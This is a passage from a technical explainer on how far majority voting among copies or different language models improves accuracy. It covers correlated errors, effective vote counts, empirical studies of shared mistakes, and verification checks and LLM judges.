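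Using different models raises the ceiling only as far as their errors differ. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that whether a model errs depends on its own random noise and on a factor that all the models share, such as how misleading the question is. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same correlation ρ in this underlying score, the error rate of an unlimited number of models approaches

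Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When the shared factor falls below the value in the outer brackets, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so further votes only strengthen the wrong majority. With 80% accuracy, the error rate can't go below 11.7% if ρ is 0.5, or below 17.3% if ρ is 0.8. Turkmen and colleagues prove that this floor applies even to the best possible rule for combining the votes.

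### What it means when all nine agree

A shared fault damages unanimous verdicts most. Take 1,000 questions from the example with nine copies:

1. On the 100 faulty questions, all nine copies are wrong, so they agree every time.
2. On the 900 ordinary questions, all nine are right with probability (8/9)⁹, or 34.6%. That makes about 312 questions. They are almost never all wrong.
3. The copies therefore agree on about 412 questions and are right on 312 of them, which is 76%.

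Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

P(right | all agree) = (0.9 × 0.346) / (0.9 × 0.346 + 0.1) = 0.757.

A unanimous verdict from nine copies is thus less reliable than a single copy's answer, which is right 80% of the time. The copies always agree on faulty questions but on only about a third of ordinary ones, so unanimity raises the probability of a shared fault from 10% to 24%. Any disagreement rules out a shared fault in this example, so even a five-to-four majority is right 89% of the time.

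The number of copies that agree has an unexpected effect:

| Copies, all in agreement | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% |
| 3 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 83.3% |
| 9 | 75.7% |
| 19 | 49.0% |

A second copy helps because it catches some of the first copy's chance errors. Each copy after that makes agreement on an ordinary question less likely, but the copies still always agree on a faulty one.

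These figures depend on two extreme assumptions. The first is that no copy ever gets a faulty question right. If each copy got them right 5% of the time, and overall accuracy stayed at 80%, a unanimous verdict of nine would be right 82% of the time. The second is that there are no ordinary questions that every copy always gets right. If the copies were always right on 60% of questions, right two times out of three on 30%, and always wrong on 10%, one copy would still be right 80% of the time, but a unanimous verdict of nine would be right 86% of the time. Adding more copies would barely change that.

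Unanimity among copies of a model can be weaker evidence than a single answer, depending on how often the model is consistently wrong compared with how often it is consistently right.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise the overlap is the effective number of votes, which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, take from survey statistics:

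N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation, across questions, between one copy being right and another being right. It differs from the ρ of Turkmen and colleagues, which describes an underlying score. The share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N for N correlated votes and p(1 − p)/N_eff for N_eff independent votes. Setting these variances equal gives the formula.

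If ρ is 0, nine votes count as nine independent votes. If ρ is above 0, N_eff approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so with ρ = 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two independent votes.

For separate runs of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that ρ doesn't measure any influence between copies. It measures how much the difficulty varies from question to question:

ρ = Var(pₖ) / ( p̄(1 − p̄) ),

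where pₖ is the probability that one copy gets question k right, and p̄ is the average of pₖ over all questions. In the shared-fault example:

1. The variance is 0.9 × (0.889 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.071.
2. Dividing by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 gives ρ = 0.44.
3. Nine copies are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0 votes, and the limit is 2.25.

### What the average hides

The effective number measures how much the vote count varies, averaged over all questions. It does not determine how often the majority is right, because ρ doesn't show whether a copy's chance of answering the difficult questions correctly is above or below 50%.

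Consider a different model with no shared fault as stark as the one above. Its copies are always right on 64% of questions, and on the other 36% each is right 44.4% of the time (4/9). A single copy is again right 80% of the time, and ρ is again 0.44. But a vote has very different effects:

| | Independent copies | Always wrong on 10% | Right 44.4% of the time on 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
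| ρ | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes from nine copies | 9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine is right | 98.0% | 89.9% | 77.2% |
| Limit with more copies | 100% | 90% | 64% |
| Unanimous nine are right | over 99.99% | 75.7% | 99.7% |

In the last column, voting makes the answers worse. Each copy is wrong slightly more often than right on the hard questions, so as copies are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on them. Unanimity is still excellent evidence in this column, because nine copies rarely all make the same mistake on a question that divides them almost evenly.

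Fortuna and Bertalanič prove a limit on how much voting can change accuracy on yes/no questions. With unlimited copies, the majority's accuracy differs from a single copy's by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ). If a single copy is 80% accurate and ρ = 0.44, the limit is 17.8 percentage points in either direction, so one can conclude only that the majority's accuracy is between about 62% and 98%.

A developer can better estimate what a majority vote adds by running each question in the same test set many times and recording how often the model gets it right. As more copies vote, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions that the model gets right more than half the time. Wrong unanimous verdicts come mainly from questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

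### More than two possible answers

When there are several possible answers, developers usually use plurality voting, in which the most common answer wins even if it has less than half the votes. The right answer can then win with, say, 40% of the votes if the other votes are scattered among several wrong answers.

For copies of one model, the outcome depends on which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%.

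1. Each run adds a vote for A with probability 0.40 and for B with probability 0.35, so A's lead over B grows by 0.05 votes per run on average.
2. Chance can put B ahead in a small group. But the expected lead grows in proportion to N, while random variation grows only with the square root of N.
3. With enough runs, A therefore almost certainly beats B, and it beats C by the same argument.

Voting raises accuracy on this question from 40% towards 100% if A is right, but lowers it from 35% towards 0% if B is right. Averaged over all questions, plurality accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right.

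Fortuna and Bertalanič prove this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables. If the right answer is more likely than a particular wrong one by δ, the probability that it fails to lead that wrong answer after N runs is at most exp(−Nδ²/2). Convergence can be slow when δ is small. With δ = 0.05, as for A and B, the bound drops below 1% only after about 3,700 runs. (The bound is cautious, and about 1,600 runs should be enough.)

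### Thirty copies of thirteen models

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the prediction on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Groups of up to 30 copies answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the most common answer was taken as the group's answer. Going from two copies to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

To test whether the limit explained this, Fortuna and Bertalanič used the runs with 30 copies to estimate how often each model gave each answer, then used those estimates to predict the plurality accuracy for groups of every size. The predictions were off by 0.48 points on average. The comparison is partly circular for groups of 30, because the estimates came from their answers, but it is a fair test for the smaller groups.

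Often at least one copy gave the right answer, but the vote didn't select it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one copy in a group of 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems. Voting discards right answers that few copies give, but a developer who can check answers, for example by running a program against tests, can use them.

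More randomness in the runs did not help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased it for Qwen2.5-7B, the copies became less correlated, so the effective number of votes rose, and more groups contained at least one right answer. But plurality accuracy stayed the same because the added variety consisted of scattered wrong answers.

The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, which kept most of the models from working the problem out first. Two models reasoned before answering anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 copies, while the others changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. A model that reasons first can take a different path in each run, so its copies are more likely to make different mistakes, which a vote can remove. The other models' small changes therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of models that reason first, although the same limit applies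 to both kinds of model.

### Averaging numerical estimates

Averages of numbers have a similar limit. If a model's estimates for question k are off by bₖ on average and vary around that average with variance σₖ², the mean of N estimates has an expected squared error of

bₖ² + σₖ²/N.

More copies reduce only the second term. The first is the counterpart of the thermometers that all read five degrees high.

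Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both terms for ten of the models on rough estimation problems, with errors counted in powers of ten. The first term made up 87% of the squared error, so even unlimited copies could remove only about 13%. Some reference answers were implausible, but excluding those questions lowered the first term's share only to 82%. On the remaining questions, using 30 copies raised the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference from 40.9% to 43.6%.

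### Copies with the randomness turned off

Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. The software then picks the most likely next word at every step, so copies with the same weights and the same prompt produce the same text. Small numerical differences between machines occasionally change a word, but that isn't an independent judgement of the question.

Each copy is then either always right or always wrong on a given question. The variance of pₖ equals p̄(1 − p̄), so ρ and N_eff are both 1 for any number of copies. Nine such copies count as one vote on whether the answer is true, and their unanimity adds no information. If the model is right 80% of the time, the nine copies' unanimous answer is also right 80% of the time, because they always agree.

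That one vote can also differ from the most common answer across random runs. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the most likely first word may lead to an answer that the model reaches less often overall than another.

The nine copies are still useful against broken or compromised machines. A Byzantine agreement protocol with nine nodes tolerates two faulty ones under partial synchrony, even when all nine run the same model at zero randomness. A developer should therefore count all nine nodes when choosing t, but treat their answers as a single vote when judging whether the result is correct.

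## Measuring how often language models that agree are right

No formula can predict how often models will make the same mistakes, but researchers have measured it, both for copies of one model and for groups of different models. Most of their results are discouraging, though some of the headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Five models and five voting rules

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters a series of questions with two possible answers. (The paper later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.) The questions came from four sets:

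- 100 factual questions from BoolQ;
- 100 from Com2Sense, about whether an everyday scenario makes sense;
- 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems;
- 100 about events that took place after the models' training data ended.

Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperature settings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the five models, which gave 125 votes per question. They then compared five rules for choosing an answer:

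1. Take the most common answer.
2. Take the answer from the run that reported the highest confidence.
3. Weight each vote by its reported confidence.
4. Weight each vote by how popular the model expects its answer to be.
5. Take the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of a group think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to say so. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% choose it, so the rule picks Harrisburg. This works only if some voters know the right answer and know that most others don't.

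No rule consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and another's from 75% to 77%, but made no difference for the other three. With only 100 questions, even the six-point gain could be luck. On the questions about future events, the majority answers were right 45% to 54% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

The worst result was on Humanity's Last Exam, where Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give an accuracy of 5.7%, or two questions out of 35. Single answers from the five models averaged between 10% and 28%, also far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because the exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule would have scored 80% here, but only because the rule itself was right on 20% of these yes/no questions. On the other sets the reversed rule did no better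 than chance, and a developer could not have known when to use it.

On Com2Sense, voting appeared to lower accuracy by 23 to 24 points for three of the four models tested, in one case from 65% to 41%. I would not rely on these figures. A majority vote over 25 runs can be that much less accurate than single answers only if the runs split fairly evenly on many questions, and such close majorities would often have changed between the two temperature settings. The majority answer changed in only 1.5% of cases, so the averages and the votes may not come from comparable counts.

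### Stable majorities and random strings

Across all four sets, the majority answer changed with temperature in 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this to mean that extra randomness changes the wording of an answer more than the judgement behind it. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the majority answer across 25 runs can stay the same even when individual runs vary. A model that gave the less common answer in 30% of runs would still change its majority answer in only about 3% of cases.

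They also tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models matched more often than chance would explain, with correlations as high as 0.35. The pattern was similar with the randomness in the models' answers turned off or on. Models therefore share habits as well as facts, though the test doesn't show how much those habits contribute to mistakes on real questions.

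None of the five models was among the strongest of 2026, and the prompts asked for a bare yes or no. Voting tends to help more when a model writes out its reasoning first, as two of the models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested did. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume a vote will help, but it doesn't show that voting never helps.

### Can voting work without a checker?

Voting can make a language model more accurate at mathematics even when no software checks the answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning 40 times and took the most common final answer, without using a checker. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% for a single answer to 74.4%. The result contradicts the claim by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues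 that voting succeeds in mathematics because software can check the answers and filter out the wrong ones.

The gains extended beyond mathematics. PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, where Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little benefit. These models are long out of date, but the reason voting helped them doesn't depend on their age.

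Wang and colleagues proposed that correct lines of reasoning tend to end at the same answer, while incorrect ones scatter. To see how much scattering helps, let q be the share of runs that give the right answer, and c the share of the wrong runs that give the most common wrong answer. With many runs, the right answer wins if

q > c(1 − q), or equivalently q > c / (1 + c).

| Share of wrong runs on one answer (c) | The right answer wins if its share exceeds |
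|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 65% | 39.4% |
| 87% | 46.5% |
| 100%, as on any yes/no question | 50% |

Each question in StrategyQA and BoolQ has only one wrong answer, so wrong answers can't scatter. The gains there must come from questions that the model gets right in more than half of its runs but wrong in its single answer.

The first three percentages in the table come from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own mathematics test, which used 128 problems each from MATH and AIME, a harder competition, and collected 200 answers to each problem. On MATH, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of problems, depending on the model, so a plain vote without a checker was right on at least 74%. When the vote was wrong, a single answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME.

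They measured this concentration only on problems that the vote got wrong, where some wrong answer must have been in the lead. They didn't measure how widely wrong answers scatter on the problems that the vote got right, which is what would explain the vote's success.

A checker is still useful because it can recover right answers that a vote would discard, but the gains that Wang and colleagues reported did not come from checkers.

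### Different models, same mistakes

A developer who replaces copies of one model with several different models hopes that their mistakes will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered wrongly.

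| Collection | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, chose the same wrong option more often. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, if two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time.

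The comparison with random choices is somewhat unfair, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would also attract people answering independently. But matching wrong answers affect a developer who counts votes, whatever the reason for the match. Different brand names also don't guarantee different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

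Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure called CAPA, which compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions.

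1. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions.
2. They would also choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%.
3. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 would mean that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 that they always agree.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to each option, where available. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

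Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of it. If the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and these cases make up a larger part of the counted errors as real errors become rarer.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The most recent test includes stronger models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions, with randomness turned off and no internet access.

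| | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for a developer who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat the average model by almost ten points and beat 11 of the 15 models individually, so it would help a developer who had no way to rank them. The vote also gave the weakest model, which was right 57.7% of the time, the same weight as the strongest.

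They interpret the last row to mean that the group collectively "knows" nearly every answer. The figure can't support this, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may overstate the overlap if the average includes questions that only one model got wrong, since one model always matches itself. A few questions were also unfair. Some referred to a document the models had not received, and one included the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". Even so, the result is consistent with those of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues.

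### Agreement as a measure of confidence

A developer might use agreement among copies of a single model only to decide which of its answers to trust. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined this use with 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each participant ran each assigned question 50 times. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

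Agreement was weakly correlated with accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The table shows how often the majority answer on GPQA was wrong, for all questions and for those where at least 80% of the runs agreed. The last two rows come from a smaller check on 48 questions with ten runs each.

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
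| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning written out | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

GPT-4.1, the largest OpenAI model tested, gave the most consistent answers, with at least 80% of them agreeing on 77% of the questions. Accepting only those answers would have reduced the error rate by just four percentage points. Opus 4.7, the top Claude model tested, showed the same pattern, although 48 questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

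The models sometimes agreed on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority chose the same content on only 35% of the questions tested. The models avoided option D whatever answer it contained.

Ding also checked whether GPT-4.1 and the Claude models shared their mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 both failed on 12 and chose the same wrong option on six, which could still be chance.

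Agreement was more useful for saving money. Stopping as soon as the runs settled on an answer used 60% fewer runs and left the error rate unchanged. High agreement is a good sign that more runs won't change the answer, whether or not it is right.

### Where different models help

Groups of different models can do well when some err too high and others too low. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to use photographs to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects, and the prices of products. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the median came closer to the truth than a typical guess.

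The median of one answer from each model beat an average of 68% of individual guesses across the tests. Part of this advantage is built in, because the middle of three guesses is never the worst. But asking one model repeatedly at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the differences between the models mattered. That result also fits the earlier finding that most of a model's error on numerical estimates is the same in every run.

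Errors have less chance to cancel out on multiple-choice questions. An estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low, but two votes for wrong options can't combine into a vote for the right one.

### Measuring it for one's own system

These results vary so much between models and types of question that a developer can't reuse a figure from any of them. The measurement is simple, and most of the effort goes into getting reliable answers to compare the models' answers with.

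1. Collect several hundred questions like those the system will face. Have people who know the subject answer them before they see what the models said.
2. Run the models exactly as the system will run them, and keep every answer. They should not see one another's answers, because agents that exchange messages can persuade one another of false claims. If the questions have options, shuffle them between runs.
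3. Group the questions by how many models agreed, and work out the accuracy of each group.
4. Take the questions that two models both got wrong, and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. To find out what chance would produce, shuffle one model's wrong answers among those questions, count the matches again, and repeat this many times.
5. Compare the vote with the best single model. Choose that model on one half of the questions and compare on the other half, since a model chosen and scored on the same questions has an unfair advantage.

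Suppose a developer tests five models on 500 questions and gets these (invented) results:

| Models that agree | Questions | Majority right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| Four | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Three or fewer | 110 | 55 | 50% |
| Total | 500 | 394 | 79% |

If the best single model gets 410 right, or 82%, the vote has made the answers slightly worse. When all five models agree, the best model's answer is the majority answer, so it is right on the same 276 questions. On the other 200, it gets 134 right, compared with 118 for the vote. The developer should therefore use the best model's answers throughout, and use the other four models to identify the 200 questions with disagreement, which should go to a person.

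The 92% is an estimate. With 24 wrong answers out of 300, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. Showing that unanimous answers are wrong less than 1% of the time takes about 300 questions with unanimous answers and no errors. An average such as the effective number of votes can't replace counting the errors in unanimous answers.

The developer should recheck the unanimous wrong answers, since some will turn out to be mistakes in the answer key. The developer should also recheck a sample of the unanimous right answers, because otherwise the corrections can only raise the models' score.

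The test also has to be repeated when a model changes. If stronger models share more of their mistakes, an upgrade could make every model more accurate and still make their agreement less informative.

### Checks that do more than count answers

For the questions that voting gets wrong, a developer needs a check that uses information the voters didn't have. This check works like the predicate in external validity, and a wrong answer can sometimes pass it too.

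| Check | What a pass shows | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | each step of a formal proof follows from the rules | the formal statement differs from the original question |
| Code tests | the program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | the tests miss the faulty case or expect the wrong output |
| Outside source | a document supports the answer | the document is wrong, or the model misreads it |
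| Comparing the reasoning where it diverges | a judge found one line of reasoning better supported | all copies reason the same way, or the judge makes the same mistake |

Proof checkers are the strictest, but they apply only to problems that someone can state formally. If a model writes the formal statement, a person should compare it with the original question, which takes much less time than checking the proof.

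Tests are a suitable way to check ordinary software, but a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs, as most of Knight and Leveson's programs did. If one model writes both the program and its tests and misreads the specification, both can contain the same mistake.

Many answers about law, medicine or current events can't be checked with a proof or a test, so the usual remedy is to look up a source. Manrique and colleagues cite a study of commercial legal research tools in the United States that retrieve documents before they answer. The tools were still wrong on 17% to 33% of questions. Giving every copy of a model the same document also creates a new shared fault, because the copies will all repeat the document's errors.

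The fourth check needs nothing from outside. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that works as follows:

1. Code splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, so that the agents' reasoning forms a tree. The tree branches wherever they part ways.
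3. At each branch, a judging model sees the reasoning up to that point and the next few steps on each side. It picks the side with the better support.
4. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer.

The judge therefore compares a few lines instead of several whole solutions. To keep it from simply following the larger group, Yang and colleagues also trained it on examples with known answers in which that group was sometimes wrong.

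On four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than majority voting. A judge that read the complete solutions did no better overall than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but some agent had the right answer, AgentAuditor found it 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. A majority vote scores zero on these cases by definition. The tests used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

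This method needs at least one agent to reason correctly. If every agent makes the same mistake at a step, the tree doesn't branch there and the judge has nothing to compare. The method can recover a correct answer that was outvoted, but it can't detect the unanimous errors that make agreement misleading.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Many developers use another language model to judge the answers because it is cheap and works on any kind of question. If the judge relies only on its training, it adds little more than another vote. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and the judge would have given the same wrong answer to 30 of those questions. The judge will probably mark those 30 as correct, and they are likely to include the mistakes that other models also make.

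Kim and colleagues simulated this by having one model judge the others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

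Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't prevent this bias if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it marks.

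A judge does better when it has something to compare the answer with. Manrique and colleagues gave their judges reference answers written by legal experts, and the judges' ranking of the models closely matched that of experts who marked answers without knowing which model had written them. In daily use, where there is no reference answer, a judge can compare the answer with a test result or the text of a statute.

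The developer can use the labelled questions from the previous test to check whether a judge is worth using. The developer gives the judge the wrong answers that all the models agreed on, without the answer key, and counts how many it approves. The developer also needs to count how many right answers it approves, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every mistake.
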